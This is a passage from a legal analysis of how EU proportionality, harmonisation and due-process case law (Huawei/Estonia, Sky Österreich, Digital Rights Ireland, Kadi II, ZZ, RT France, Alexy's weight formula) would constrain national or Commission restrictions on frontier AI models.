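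The operator sued in Tallinn. The court there asked the Court of Justice, in a question published on EUR-Lex, whether the authorities could skip checks they had apparently not been obliged to make: whether Huawei's risks applied to this particular equipment, what the equipment did in the network, and whether problems with China extended to Huawei.

Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, an independent adviser to the Court of Justice, gave her opinion on 19 March 2026. According to the Court's press release *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-354/24* (2026), she considers that a state may in principle exclude equipment because its manufacturer endangers national security. In her view, the state cannot act on "a general suspicion" but must assess the specific use of the equipment and the risks involved, and a court must be able to review the decision, including its proportionality.

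A specific assessment does not have to find a flaw in the equipment. MediaLaws' *5G Infrastructure, National Security and EU Constitutionalism* quotes the opinion as allowing authorities to consider the type of equipment, its manufacturer and the country where the manufacturer is based. Ćapeta says that EU judges cannot make such technical and political assessments themselves. National authorities must give the reviewing court reasonable explanations for finding a genuine risk, and the court may use special procedures to examine secret evidence. This standard seems less demanding than the "real proof of a threat" that Courthouse News' *Huawei ban faces EU law test as adviser weighs telecom security clash* reports governments need.

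EU bodies and national authorities had jointly assessed the risks of 5G networks, and the Commission had identified Huawei as a supplier with materially higher risks. These documents were not binding, but Ćapeta thinks Estonia could draw on them to explain its decision. A state that acted alone against an AI model would lack this support unless the AI Office or a similar body had already reached a comparable view of that model.

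The operator also claimed that Estonia had taken its property. Ćapeta regards the measure as a limit on how the operator may use its equipment, for which the state owes compensation only if the burden is disproportionate. The Tallinn court would have to consider whether the operator had enough time to adapt, counting from when the government first proposed the new rules. A hospital or bank that had built its systems around a banned AI model could similarly argue that its deadline was too short.

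An Advocate General's opinion does not bind the Court, which had apparently not given judgment by early October 2026. *Procesul Huawei împotriva statului român a fost suspendat* (Moise, 2026) reports that on 1 July a Bucharest court suspended Huawei's own challenge to its exclusion from Romania's 5G networks until the Estonian case is decided. The opinion in Autovici, a case about Lithuania's exclusion of two companies from public contracts on security grounds, takes a similar view. According to Mondaq's summary, *CJEU Advocate General Outlines Strict Safeguards For National Security Exclusions*, the state must establish a real, present and sufficiently serious threat, let the company present evidence, and review the exclusion periodically.

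### Why the AI Act leaves a state less room

Denmark could set its own policy on vitamins because no EU legislation then governed adding them to everyday food. Where the EU has fully harmonised a subject, courts test a national rule against the EU legislation, and the state cannot simply rely on Article 36. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 TFEU, which allows the EU to replace differing national laws with common rules for the internal market. Gill-Pedro (2025), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act*, concludes that the Act fully harmonises the duties of providers of high-risk AI systems and leaves states very little room to add to them.

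Gill-Pedro does not discuss general-purpose models, but a Member State would seem to have an even weaker case for restricting them. Article 88 of the Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on those models. A Member State that banned a frontier model because it considered the Act's safety duties too weak would be replacing the EU legislature's decision with its own. Unless it could rely on an exception in the Act or the Treaties, it would probably lose without the court examining its evidence of danger.

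A provider established in Ireland could also invoke the e-Commerce Directive of 2000, which generally leaves regulation of an online service to its home state. Another state may restrict a particular service to protect health or security, but it must normally notify the Commission and ask the home state to act first. In a 2023 case brought by Google Ireland, the Court of Justice held that this exception does not cover general rules for a whole category of services. A developer based only in the United States could rely on neither the Directive nor the Treaty freedom to provide services.

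### National action against a risky AI system

Articles 79 to 82 of the AI Act let national authorities act against risky AI systems. A system is a finished application, such as a chat assistant or a recruitment tool, as distinct from the model it is built on. Under Article 79, an authority with sufficient reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must check whether it complies with the Act. If the system does not comply, the authority orders the company to fix, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company does not, the authority can provisionally ban the system in its own country, and must tell the Commission and the other member states what is wrong and how the company has responded.

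The ban counts as justified if nobody objects within three months, or within 30 days if the case concerns one of the Act's outright prohibitions, such as the one on certain kinds of manipulation. If another state objects, or the Commission thinks the ban breaches EU law, Article 81 requires the Commission to consult both sides and decide whether the ban is justified. If it is, every Member State has to restrict the system; otherwise the ban must end. The national authority therefore has to establish the breach at the outset, but it does not need the Commission's agreement before it acts.

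Article 82 allows an authority to demand further safeguards for a system that is dangerous even though it complies with the Act, but only if the system is "high-risk". That category depends mostly on how the system is used, for example in hiring or policing. Article 80 deals with providers who wrongly claim that their system is not high-risk. A general chat assistant is not high-risk merely because the model behind it is very capable. If it broke no rule of the Act but helped users write malicious software, neither Article 79 nor Article 82 would give a national authority a clear basis for banning it.

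The Act's division between systems and models also limits national authorities. Where one company develops both the model and the assistant built on it, the Act gives the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over the assistant. A French authority could act against another company's hiring tool that runs on the model, but removing that tool would leave the model on sale. To restrict the model itself, the authority would have to ask the Commission to use the Commission's powers.

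### The exceptions in Article 114

Article 114(4) lets a state keep stricter rules that it already had when the EU harmonised the subject. The state must notify the Commission and explain which major need, such as health or public security, the rules serve. Denmark wanted to keep limits on nitrites in meat that were stricter than those in a 1995 directive, and the Commission refused. The Court of Justice held in 2003 that Denmark did not need new scientific evidence, because a state may assess an uncertain risk differently from the EU legislature. But Denmark did have to prove that its rules protected health better and went no further than necessary. According to the Court's press release, it annulled the refusal because the Commission had not taken sufficient account of a scientific opinion that questioned the directive's limits.

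The exception for existing national rules is the easiest to justify, but it is of little use for frontier models because no Member State appears to have had a law restricting them when the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024.

New national rules fall under Article 114(5), which is much stricter. The state needs new scientific evidence about the protection of the environment or the working environment, and a problem specific to that state that arose after harmonisation. It must also wait for the Commission's decision, which normally takes up to six months, and the rules count as approved if the Commission doesn't respond in time. Upper Austria tried to use this provision to ban genetically modified crops in 2003. The Commission refused after EFSA found no new evidence, and the Court of Justice upheld the refusal in 2007, partly because Upper Austria's small farms were not a problem specific to it.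 A biological weapon or a cyberattack is not mainly an environmental or workplace risk, and a model that helped with either would threaten every Member State. A national ban on safety grounds therefore does not seem to qualify for this exception.

Article 114(10) provides for EU legislation to include, where appropriate, safeguard clauses that let states take provisional measures under EU supervision, but it gives states no power itself. Articles 79 to 82 of the AI Act work in this way. Under an older clause, Italy suspended sales of food made from certain types of genetically modified maize in 2000, and Monsanto challenged the ban. *GM Foods, Risk, Precaution and the Internal Market* describes the resulting 2003 judgment as the first in which the Court directly applied precaution to a state's power to ban such food provisionally. As in Pfizer, the authority first needed as complete a risk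 assessment as the circumstances allowed.

Italy later tried to stop farmers from growing another type of genetically modified maize, under legislation that allowed emergency measures only where a serious risk was evident. In Fidenato (2017), the Court held that the precautionary principle did not lower that standard, partly because the maize had already passed a full safety assessment. That reason is weaker for AI, but an authority must still meet the conditions of the safeguard clause. Under Article 79, it must find a breach of the Act.

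### What may remain national

A government could try to avoid these limits by calling its ban a national security measure. Article 2(3) of the AI Act leaves the states' powers over national security intact, and a model that could help attackers shut down a power grid raises security concerns. If the Court follows Advocate General Ćapeta, the government would still have to explain the specific threat and satisfy EU proportionality review. Unlike Estonia, it could also face the objection that the AI Act makes the Commission responsible for supervising the most capable models, whereas EU telecom law requires states to keep their networks secure. The state would probably have a stronger case for keeping a model out of its power stations than for banning it nationwide.

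How much freedom states keep over the use of AI is disputed. Gill-Pedro argues that a public authority may always decide not to use an AI system, and that providers cannot challenge this under EU free movement or fundamental rights law. Gill-Pedro compares such decisions to "selling arrangements", such as shop opening hours, which EU law generally leaves to the states if they affect all sellers equally. On this view, a ministry could refuse to use a frontier model without first proving that it is dangerous.

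The text of the Act partly supports a stricter reading. According to its first recital, the Act prevents states from restricting the use of AI systems, as well as their development and marketing, unless it expressly authorises the restriction. Other provisions expressly let states adopt stricter laws on some biometric systems and better protection for workers, which would hardly be necessary if states were already free to restrict use. But a recital cannot create a duty by itself, and nothing in the Act requires a public body to buy AI. Gill-Pedro's argument is therefore convincing where an authority decides to do a task without AI, but weaker where it wants AI and excludes one named supplier, because the Autovici opinion applies EU law to such exclusions.

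The role of national courts is also unsettled. They must set aside national rules that conflict with the AI Act, but the Act does not specify whether a person who fears harm could use ordinary liability law to ask a national judge to take a model off the market. The provider would object that such an order amounted to a national safety ban and that only the Commission may enforce the Act's rules on models. A claim based on a separate duty, such as copyright or data protection, is easier to defend because the Act leaves those laws in place. Italy's data protection authority relied on data protection law when it restricted chatbots.

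## Data retention and broadcasting fees: how the right at stake changes the burden

Pfizer, Bayer and the Estonian telecom operator were all defending commercial interests, which judges tend to protect less closely than personal rights such as privacy. In two judgments, the Court of Justice upheld one directive and struck down another. The judgments make a useful comparison because the EU legislature had adopted both directives, and the Court decided the cases less than fifteen months apart with the same reporting judge.

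### Ninety seconds of football

In August 2009 the pay-television company Sky Österreich bought the exclusive right to broadcast Europa League matches in Austria for three seasons. The public broadcaster ORF agreed to pay Sky €700 a minute to use extracts in its news programmes. That agreement ended in October 2010, when Austria applied a new EU rule that let any broadcaster use short extracts from events of high public interest. The owner of the rights could charge only the extra cost of providing access to its signal. Sky had no extra cost, so the Austrian regulator ordered it to let ORF use the extracts for free.

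The Austrian appeal body doubted that this was proportionate, partly because the German and Austrian constitutional courts had objected to free extracts. It asked whether the EU rule breached the right to property (Article 17 of the Charter) or the freedom to conduct a business (Article 16).

In *Sky Österreich v ORF* (2013), the Court of Justice first rejected Sky's property claim. Exclusive broadcasting rights can count as property because they have a market value. But Sky signed its contract after the directive containing the new rule entered into force in December 2007, so it never acquired a protected right to charge more than the rule allowed. A court could similarly reject an AI provider's claim to a property right to sell a model free of the AI Act's conditions if the provider released the model after the Act entered into force in August 2024. The provider would still own its software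 and trade secrets, but it would have no property right to market them on any terms it liked.

Article 16 did apply, because the freedom to conduct a business includes choosing one's customers and setting one's prices. However, the article recognises this freedom only "in accordance with" EU law and national laws and practices. The Court noted that the other freedoms in the same part of the Charter are worded differently, and concluded that authorities may subject business to "a broad range of interventions" in the public interest.

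Applying the test, the Court found that the rule left the essence of the freedom intact, since Sky could still broadcast the matches and sell its rights. The rule had the legitimate aim of protecting the public's freedom to receive information and the diversity of the media, both guaranteed by Article 11. It was suitable for that aim because even a broadcaster with little money could now report on major events.

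On necessity, the Court accepted that a higher fee, based for example on what Sky had paid for its rights, would have restricted Sky less. But it reasoned that such a fee could have deterred some broadcasters from asking for extracts, and so would not have served the aim equally well. The judgment doesn't estimate how many broadcasters would have been deterred or cite evidence that ORF would have been one of them. It was enough that the legislature "could legitimately consider" the milder rule less effective.

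When it finally weighed the competing interests, the Court relied on the limits the legislature had set. Broadcasters could use the extracts only in general news programmes and had to name the source, and no extract should exceed ninety seconds. Companies bidding for exclusive rights could also offer less for them in future. The legislature was therefore entitled to put the public's access to information before Sky's freedom of contract.

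The Court's review was light in that it accepted a reasonable prediction without proof, but *The freedom to conduct a business and the right to receive information for free*, an annotation on the judgment, calls the Court's examination of business freedom very thorough. A provider that pleads only Article 16 can therefore expect judges to check every step, but it will probably lose if the legislature's predictions are reasonable and the restriction has clear limits. Amazon later pleaded business freedom before the General Court to challenge its duties as a very large online platform, also without success.

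### Records of almost everyone's calls

The Data Retention Directive of 2006 required phone and internet companies to store records of their customers' communications for between six months and two years, so that the authorities could use them to investigate serious crime. The records covered who had contacted whom, when, for how long and from where, but not what they had said. The campaign group Digital Rights Ireland challenged the directive in the Irish High Court. In Austria, the government of Carinthia and more than 11,000 individuals challenged the national law that implemented it.

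In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice first noted that communications records can show where people live, where they go each day and whom they know. Storing them limits the rights to private life and data protection (Articles 7 and 8) even if nobody suffers any inconvenience, and giving the authorities access limits the right to private life further. The Court considered the interference particularly serious, and added that people who are not told when someone uses their records are likely to feel under constant surveillance.

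The Court then held that the legislature's discretion may be limited, depending on factors including the subject area, the nature of the right, and the seriousness and purpose of the interference. Because data protection matters greatly to private life and the interference was wide and serious, the Court concluded that it had to review the legislature's choices strictly.

Even under strict review, the directive passed the early steps. It left the essence of the right to private life intact because it did not allow the authorities to learn the content of communications. Fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim, and the Charter protects a right to security. The challengers objected that criminals could use anonymous services or services the directive did not cover. The Court replied that such gaps made the measure less effective but not unsuitable. A provider may get the same reply, at least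 at this step, if it opposes an order against its model because people can download a similar one elsewhere.

The directive failed on necessity. The Court held that even an aim as important as fighting terrorism does not by itself make a measure necessary, and that limits on data protection must go no further than strictly necessary. It found these faults:

- The directive covered everyone who used a phone or the internet, including people with no link to crime, however remote. It had no exception for lawyers or others bound by professional secrecy, and did not confine storage to a period, area or group connected with a threat.
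- It set no objective test for which crimes were serious enough to justify access. The authorities did not need approval from a court or an independent body before they looked at the records.
- It fixed a minimum of six months for every category of data, whether or not that category was useful for so long, and gave no objective criteria for choosing a longer period.

The rules on data security were also too weak. They let companies consider cost when they chose their level of protection, and did not require them to keep the data in the EU. The Court declared the whole directive invalid.

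Even under strict review, the Court accepted that the records were a valuable tool without requiring the legislature to prove how many crimes they would solve. It mentioned that EU justice ministers had reached the same conclusion about their value in 2002. The Court was much more demanding about limits. The legislature had to write clear rules into the directive to keep the interference to what was strictly necessary, and it could not leave that task to the Member States.

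### How far the right explains the difference

In both cases the directive limited a Charter right and the Court asked whether Article 52(1) justified the limitation, so neither judgment shifted the burden of justification. The legislature could rely on a reasonable prediction to justify limiting Sky's right, but it needed precise safeguards to justify limiting the rights of phone and internet users.

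The right at stake only partly explains why the Court reviewed the two measures differently. Sky lost some income from short news clips, whereas the Data Retention Directive affected almost the entire European population. The public's right to information also supported the restriction on Sky. The two cases therefore leave open how the Court would treat a trivial limit on privacy or a ruinous limit on a business. The seriousness of the interference is one of the factors in Digital Rights Ireland, so an order that took a company's main product off the market could presumably face closer review. The provider could point out that Sky kept its business, while a withdrawal order would end sales of the model.

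*The freedom to conduct a business as a driver for AI governance* (Neves, 2023) argues that business freedom under Article 16 is not a "diminished" right and that fundamental rights have no abstract ranking. Writing about the Commission's proposal for the AI Act, Neves accepts that the risks of AI may justify restrictions, but argues that neither the existence of a law nor the urgency of regulating AI is enough to justify them. Digital Rights Ireland supports the point about urgency, since the fight against terrorism was urgent too. But Sky Österreich is hard to reconcile with treating all rights alike, because the Court drew a legal conclusion from the unusual wording of Article 16. The better reading is that restrictions on business freedom must pass the full proportionality test, but the authority has more discretion at each step.

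A measure that is mild for a provider can be severe for its users. Suppose the Commission considered it excessive to withdraw a powerful model from the market, and instead asked the legislature to make providers store every conversation with such models for two years, so that investigators could look for attempts to build weapons. Providers could keep selling their models, and their main complaint would be the cost. But like the Data Retention Directive, the law would cover millions of people whom nobody suspects of anything, and unlike the directive, it would store what they wrote. The Court found that the directive left the essence of private life intact because it excluded content, so this law might face an even stronger challenge. A provider that proposes monitoring as the less restrictive alternative would have to explain how to monitor misuse without storing every conversation.

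### Whether a model is expression, information or science

The provider would want to invoke a right that triggers closer review. Freedom of expression and information (Article 11) is the obvious candidate, because the Court of Justice stressed its importance in a democratic society when it ruled against Sky. Freedom of the arts and sciences (Article 13) is another. If the provider invoked either right, the Commission would probably have to explain more carefully why a narrower measure would not work. The provider could still lose, as RT France did when the General Court upheld the EU's 2022 ban on its broadcasts even though the ban limited freedom of expression.

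No EU court appears to have decided whether releasing a general-purpose model, generating its output or using it falls under Article 11 or 13. The answer may differ for each activity.

A provider can release a model by publishing its weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds, so that anyone can download and run it. A developer who publishes weights with a paper explaining them can plausibly claim to be imparting information under Article 11. The Commission would answer that the weights are unreadable to people, who use them mainly to operate a machine. The claim is weaker for a provider that keeps the weights secret and sells access over the internet, because that looks more like supplying a service, which Article 16 already covers.

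A model's output could be seen as the expression of its provider or its user. The provider selects the training data and decides which requests the model should refuse, and it could compare these decisions to those of an editor. Yet it does not read or approve each answer before the user sees it. Claiming the answers as its own speech would also make it harder for the provider to deny responsibility when one of them defamed someone. The user often has a better claim. A journalist who drafts an article with a model and publishes it under her own name is still expressing herself.

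Users can also argue that they receive information from the model, and Digital Rights Ireland gives them some support. The Court of Justice thought it "not inconceivable" that data retention would change how people used phones and the internet and so affect their freedom of expression. This suggests that a measure aimed at a means of communication can affect Article 11 rights even if it bans no particular statement. But the Court did not rule on the point, because it had already declared the directive invalid on other grounds.

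If users can get similar help from other models, losing one limits their access to information only slightly. The provider might reply that its model can do things no other model can, which would make the interference more serious. But the provider would then struggle to argue that the order is pointless because rival models are just as dangerous. It could consistently make both arguments only if its model's unique abilities are separate from the dangerous ones, for example if the model is uniquely good at translation but no better than its rivals at hacking. In that case the Commission would have to explain why it did not restrict only the hacking.

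Article 13 protects scientific research from constraint and requires respect for academic freedom. In 2020 the Court of Justice held that a Hungarian law that had forced the Central European University to move most of its teaching out of Budapest breached both academic freedom and business freedom. Institutions can therefore benefit from Article 13, but a university differs greatly from a company selling subscriptions. A provider's experiments on its own model look like research, but offering the finished model to the public does not become research merely because the provider learns from how people use it.

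Independent scientists, whether they use a model to study proteins or test it for dangerous behaviour, would have a stronger case against a withdrawal order that cut them off along with everyone else. The Commission could reduce this problem by letting vetted laboratories keep their access, which would also make the order easier to defend as necessary. The AI Act excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research, but this exclusion does not cover a model that a company sells to the public.

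Users, scientists and firms that build services on a model may not be able to challenge a Commission order addressed to the model's provider. The challengers in Digital Rights Ireland could start in national courts because they had national measures to challenge, but a Commission order might leave a national court with nothing to review. The provider would then have to raise its users' interests, probably when arguing that the order does more harm than good.

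The Commission can also rely on Article 11. In Sky Österreich, the public's freedom to receive information justified the restriction. If a model were manipulating voters on a large scale, the Commission could argue that restricting it protected the same freedom. A court would then have to weigh competing claims to freedom of information.

### A formula for rights and uncertain evidence

The two judgments show that more serious interferences need stronger justification, but they give no scale. The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy has proposed one for the final step of the test, proportionality in the strict sense. Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, starts from two rules. The more a measure harms one right or principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other, and the heavier the interference, the more certain the factual assumptions behind it must be. His weight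 formula combines them:

W = (Wi × Ii × Ri) / (Wj × Ij × Rj)

The letter i stands for the right that the measure limits, such as the provider's business freedom, and j for the competing aim, such as public safety. W, the result, is the weight of the right relative to the aim in the particular case. The other terms are:

- Wi and Wj are the abstract weights, meaning how important the right and the aim are in general, regardless of the case. Alexy gives the right to life a higher abstract weight than the general freedom to act as one likes.
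- Ii is how severely the measure interferes with the right. Ij is how severely the competing aim would suffer without the measure. Each is light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4).
- Ri and Rj are the reliability of the factual assumptions on each side. An assumption scores 1 if it is reliable, 1/2 if it is plausible and 1/4 if it is merely not evidently false.

If the result is above 1, the right prevails and the measure is disproportionate. If it is below 1, the competing aim prevails. A result of exactly 1 is a stalemate, which leaves the state, and especially the legislature, free to adopt the measure or not, as Alexy explains in *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality*.

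Two German cases illustrate the scale. The Federal Constitutional Court treated mandatory health warnings on tobacco as a light interference with producers' freedom and the health risks of smoking as great. If the assumptions on both sides are reliable, the result is 1/4, so the warnings are clearly proportionate. The same court upheld the criminal ban on cannabis, although it considered the legislature's assumptions about the ban's benefits no more than "maintainable", which corresponds to a reliability value of 1/2. Alexy infers from that outcome that the interference with liberty was at most moderate, even if the danger to public health was serious, because a serious interference would have given 2.

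The same method works for a frontier model. Suppose the feared harm is serious (4) and the Commission's evidence is plausible (1/2). The abstract weights are equal, so they cancel, and the restriction's effect on the provider is certain (1). The numerator is then the severity of the restriction, and the denominator is 4 × 1/2 = 2. The table also includes results for reliable evidence and for evidence that is merely not evidently false.

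| Severity of the restriction | Reliable evidence (1) | Plausible evidence (1/2) | Not evidently false (1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light (1) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Moderate (2) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Serious (4) | 1 | 2 | 4 |

A duty to warn users about the model's dangers might be a light restriction. With plausible evidence the result is 0.5, so the duty is proportionate and the provider must bring more evidence. Even if the provider weakened the Commission's evidence to 1/4, the result would rise only to 1, and the duty could still stand. To defeat the duty, the provider would also have to show that the duty harms it more than the Commission assumed.

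Limiting a dangerous function to vetted customers might be a moderate restriction. If the Commission's evidence is plausible, valued at 1/2, the result is 1 and the restriction only just stands. If the provider's tests reduced that value to 1/4, the result would be 2 and the restriction would fail. The Commission would then need to answer those tests with evidence that brings its case back to at least 1/2.

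Withdrawing the model from the EU market would probably be a serious restriction, and if the Commission's evidence is plausible, the result is 2. To bring the result down to 1, the Commission would have to produce reliable evidence or choose a milder measure. If its evidence were rated only 1/4, the result would be 4, and improving the evidence to 1/2 would bring it down only to 2.

On these assumptions, each step up in severity requires a step up in the quality of the evidence. That evidence must address the measure's effect as well as the danger, because Rj concerns what the measure would achieve for the competing aim. Strong proof that a model can help build a weapon would not justify setting Rj at 1 if it remained doubtful whether withdrawing the model would make anyone safer.

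The dispute about Article 16 affects the abstract weights in the formula. Suppose a court gave business freedom a weight of 1 and the protection of life a weight of 2. The result for withdrawal on plausible evidence would fall from 2 to 1, and the Commission could act without reliable evidence. If the provider could instead invoke freedom of expression, and the court gave that freedom a weight of 2 as well, the result would return to 2 and the Commission would again need reliable evidence. Neves would reject the lower weight for business freedom.

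### Limits of the formula

EU courts do not use the formula, and it may not even describe German practice well. *Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality* argues that Alexy's account fits the German court's decisions only in part, and least well where the court finds a law unconstitutional. The formula also fits Digital Rights Ireland poorly. The Court of Justice struck down the directive because it lacked limits and safeguards, which the Court examined under necessity, whereas the formula covers only the weighing that comes afterwards.

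Sceptics such as the philosopher Jürgen Habermas also doubt that judges have any rational standard for weighing rights against each other. Alexy replies that judges give reasons for calling an interference light or serious, and that others can criticise those reasons. The numbers merely stand for such judgments. This is a fair defence of the formula as a way of organising an argument, but a court cannot use it to decide whether evidence from a particular hacking test is plausible or merely not evidently false, and the whole result can depend on that choice.

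Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, propose a method without numbers, which treats rights as rules that apply by default until a sufficiently strong reason displaces them. They think rights are generally difficult to rank in the abstract, so they compare them within specific scenarios of how people will use an AI system. New evidence can reverse the conclusion, which suits a technology that changes quickly but makes it harder for a company to know in advance how much evidence will be enough.

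A more serious objection for frontier AI is that the simple scale stops at 4. A cyberattack that closes several hospitals for a week could score 4, and so could an engineered pandemic that kills millions. If the evidence for each is worth 1/4, withdrawing the model gives a result of 4 and is disproportionate in both cases. Many people would accept a withdrawal on weaker evidence to prevent the pandemic than to prevent the cyberattack, but the simple scale cannot reflect this.

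Alexy also offers a finer scale with nine steps, on which the values double from 1 to 256. A court could rate the pandemic at 256 and the withdrawal, as the least severe of the serious interferences, at 64. With evidence rated at 1/4, the result is 64 / (256 × 1/4) = 1, and the withdrawal could stand. This resolves part of the objection, but the finer scale also has a maximum, so a disaster that killed a million people and one that killed a billion might both score 256. Alexy doubts that more steps would help, because lawyers could no longer explain the difference between them.

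*A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* examines another approach, a theory that sets a threshold of harm above which outcomes count as catastrophic and the usual trade-offs between risks and benefits need not apply. A threshold would separate the pandemic from the hospital attack. It could also let a very small chance of catastrophe outweigh any ordinary benefit, which would bring back the demand for zero risk that the EU courts rejected in Pfizer. Those courts have not specified how much greater severity can make up for weaker evidence.

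## Kadi and RT France: what must be shown against a named party

The directives in Sky Österreich and Digital Rights Ireland applied to whole industries, but an order to withdraw a frontier model would name one company and call its product dangerous, perhaps on evidence the company is not allowed to see. The closest comparisons are sanctions cases, in which the EU has frozen a man's assets or banned a broadcaster because of what it believed they had done.

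Article 47 of the Charter guarantees an effective remedy before an independent court. People must be able to find out why an authority acted against them, so that they can decide whether to sue, and the court must be able to check those reasons. Article 41 adds the rights to be heard before an adverse decision and to see the file, subject to legitimate confidentiality. Authorities may limit these rights under Article 52(1), including on grounds of secrecy or urgency.

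### The five allegations against Yassin Kadi

In October 2001, at the request of the United States, a United Nations committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as an associate of Osama bin Laden and al-Qaeda. The EU froze his assets two days later. In 2008 the Court of Justice annulled the freeze because the Council had never told him what evidence it had against him, but the Court left the freeze in place for up to three months to allow time to correct the fault. The UN committee then released a summary of its reasons. The Commission sent it to Kadi, considered his comments and kept him on the list, although it had no evidence beyond the summary.

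The General Court annulled that decision too, and the Commission, the Council and the United Kingdom appealed. In *Yassin Abdullah Kadi, Re* (2013), usually called Kadi II, the Court of Justice held that a decision affecting someone individually needs "a sufficiently solid factual basis". Judges may not only ask whether the reasons sound convincing in the abstract. If the person challenges the decision, the authority must establish that its reasons are well founded; the person does not have to prove them unfounded. The authority can withhold some of its evidence if what it produces supports the reasons.

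The Court asked whether each allegation was specific enough for Kadi to answer, and then whether anything supported it.

| Allegation | Kadi's answer | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| He founded and directed a charity that had links to al-Qaeda | The charity did humanitarian work and had closed by 1998 | No evidence of the links |
| In 1992 he hired a man with ties to bin Laden to run its European offices | He had no grounds for suspicion at the time | Too old to justify keeping him on the list in 2008 without further support |
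| A militant leader said in 1995 that the charity supported fighters in Bosnia | He did not know the man and had given no such support | No evidence that the statement was accurate |
| People may have planned an attack at a Bosnian bank in which he was a major shareholder | Auditors' reports did not suggest that the bank was involved in terrorism | No evidence of the planning |
| His firms in Albania passed money to extremists | The claim was too vague | It named no firms, dates or extremists |

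Kadi won even though the Court accepted that a listing may rest on suspicion rather than proof of guilt. The allegation about the bank failed because the Commission could not support it once Kadi had answered it in detail, not because it was worded as a possibility. Because the freeze was preventive, one specific and substantiated reason would have been enough to uphold it, as long as that reason could justify the freeze by itself.

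Suppose the Commission withdrew a model because it could help people build biological weapons and break into computer systems, and a court then found the weapons evidence insufficient. The court could still uphold the order on the hacking evidence alone. But that evidence would have to justify withdrawing the whole model, and the provider would argue that it justified only switching off the hacking functions.

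The Court thought the allegation from 1992 might have been enough to justify the first listing, but not a decision to maintain it years later. Evidence about an AI model may become outdated much sooner, because providers update their models often. A test of one version may provide little evidence about the version on sale when the Commission acts or renews its order.

The Commission relied on the UN summary and did not have the underlying evidence. The Court held that the Commission's failure to disclose that evidence did not in itself breach Kadi's rights, and that the General Court had erred in finding otherwise. Without the evidence, however, the allegations remained unproven. An American or British testing institute might similarly tell the Commission that a model is dangerous but refuse to share its results. The Commission could use the warning as a reason to investigate, but if the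 provider disputed it, the Commission would need other evidence to support an order.

### Evidence that the company may not see

In 2006 the British government refused entry on public security grounds to a man known as ZZ, who had French and Algerian nationality. According to the immigration law website EIN, a special tribunal dismissed his appeal in 2008, relying partly on evidence he was not allowed to see. The Court of Appeal in London asked the Court of Justice how much he was entitled to know.

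In *ZZ v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2013), the Court held that an authority may withhold information about its grounds only as far as strictly necessary, and must always disclose their essence. The right to see the supporting evidence is weaker, since revealing it might endanger an informant or expose an investigative method. WLR Daily's *ZZ (France) v Secretary of State for the Home Department (No 2)* (2014) reports that the English judges applied this in January 2014, holding that the need to protect secret evidence could not justify withholding the essence of the grounds.

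ZZ concerned a citizen's right to enter another Member State, but Reneman argues in *Expulsion of EU Citizens on the Basis of Secret Information* that the judgment is relevant to other fields of EU law. Samantha Knights, quoted in *Judging the Charter*, also thinks it should apply widely because the Court interpreted Article 47 broadly. Kadi II supports their view, because the Court relied on ZZ in that case when it set out how judges should handle secret evidence in sanctions cases.

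Under that procedure, the judges can ask the authority for any relevant evidence, and it cannot refuse on grounds of secrecy. They decide whether there is a good reason to keep the evidence from the other side. If there isn't, the authority can disclose the evidence or stop relying on it. If there is, the judges may take it into account and can have the authority give the other side a summary. They must consider whether the evidence deserves less weight because the person it concerns has had no chance to answer it. The General Court's rules of procedure have provided for such evidence since 2015.

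In a dispute about a frontier model, much of the confidential evidence would come from the provider, which could not object that this evidence had been withheld from it. But the Commission might also have evidence the provider had not seen, such as an intelligence report on a group that misused the model, the name of an employee who raised concerns, or a rival's test results. It might also want to keep its test questions secret, because a provider that knew them could train the model to pass without making it safer.

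The Commission could probably withhold the test questions if it disclosed which version of the model it had tested, what it had asked the model to do, whether the safeguards were switched on and how often the model succeeded. The provider could then run similar tests and challenge the method. A bare statement that the model "provides dangerous biological assistance" would give the provider as little to answer as the claim about Kadi's Albanian firms gave him. Even with those disclosures, a court might give less weight to the test if the questions were withheld, because nobody else could repeat it.

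### Banning RT France without a hearing

On 1 March 2022, five days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Council banned the distribution in the EU of anything produced by RT France and certain other Russian outlets. Euronews (2022) lists the banned outlets as five RT editions and the news agency Sputnik. The ban covered television, satellite and the internet, and was to last until 31 July. RT France was a French company owned by a Russian association that the Russian state funded. It had been on air since 2017, and the French media regulator had never penalised it.

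RT France sued within a week. The General Court refused to suspend the ban but decided the case in under five months, four days before the ban was due to expire. It was the first ruling by the court's Grand Chamber, a panel of fifteen judges, under the expedited procedure (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2022).

RT France complained that the Council had neither heard it nor shown it the evidence before banning its broadcasts. Earlier judgments had allowed the EU to freeze assets without a prior hearing, because a warning would let the owner move the money. In *RT France v Council of the European Union* (2022), the General Court extended this exception to the broadcasting ban, holding that the Council may also skip the hearing where action is extremely urgent and delay would make the measure ineffective. At the time, people expected the war to be short, and the judges thought that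 broadcasts in its first days could be particularly harmful to public opinion.

The court added that a hearing would have made no difference. A company denied a hearing must show that the outcome might have been different with one. RT France admitted that it would have presented the same arguments and evidence it later gave the court, and nothing it said could have changed what it had already broadcast.

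A model provider would have a stronger argument that a hearing could change the Commission's decision. It might show that the testers had used an outdated version, or offer to repair the safeguard that had failed. The Commission would also find it hard to plead urgency if it had been studying the model for months. Its best case for acting without warning would be against a provider about to publish the weights of a dangerous model, since a warning might lead the provider to publish them sooner.

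Kadi II requires an authority to hear the listed party before renewing a listing, even where no hearing was needed the first time. If the same rule applied to AI, the Commission could perhaps urgently suspend a model without hearing the provider first, but it would have to consider the provider's response before extending the suspension.

### Evidence from the broadcasts

The General Court applied the standard from Kadi II. The Council had to show, with specific and concrete evidence, that Russia's leadership controlled RT France and that the channel had spread propaganda in support of the invasion.

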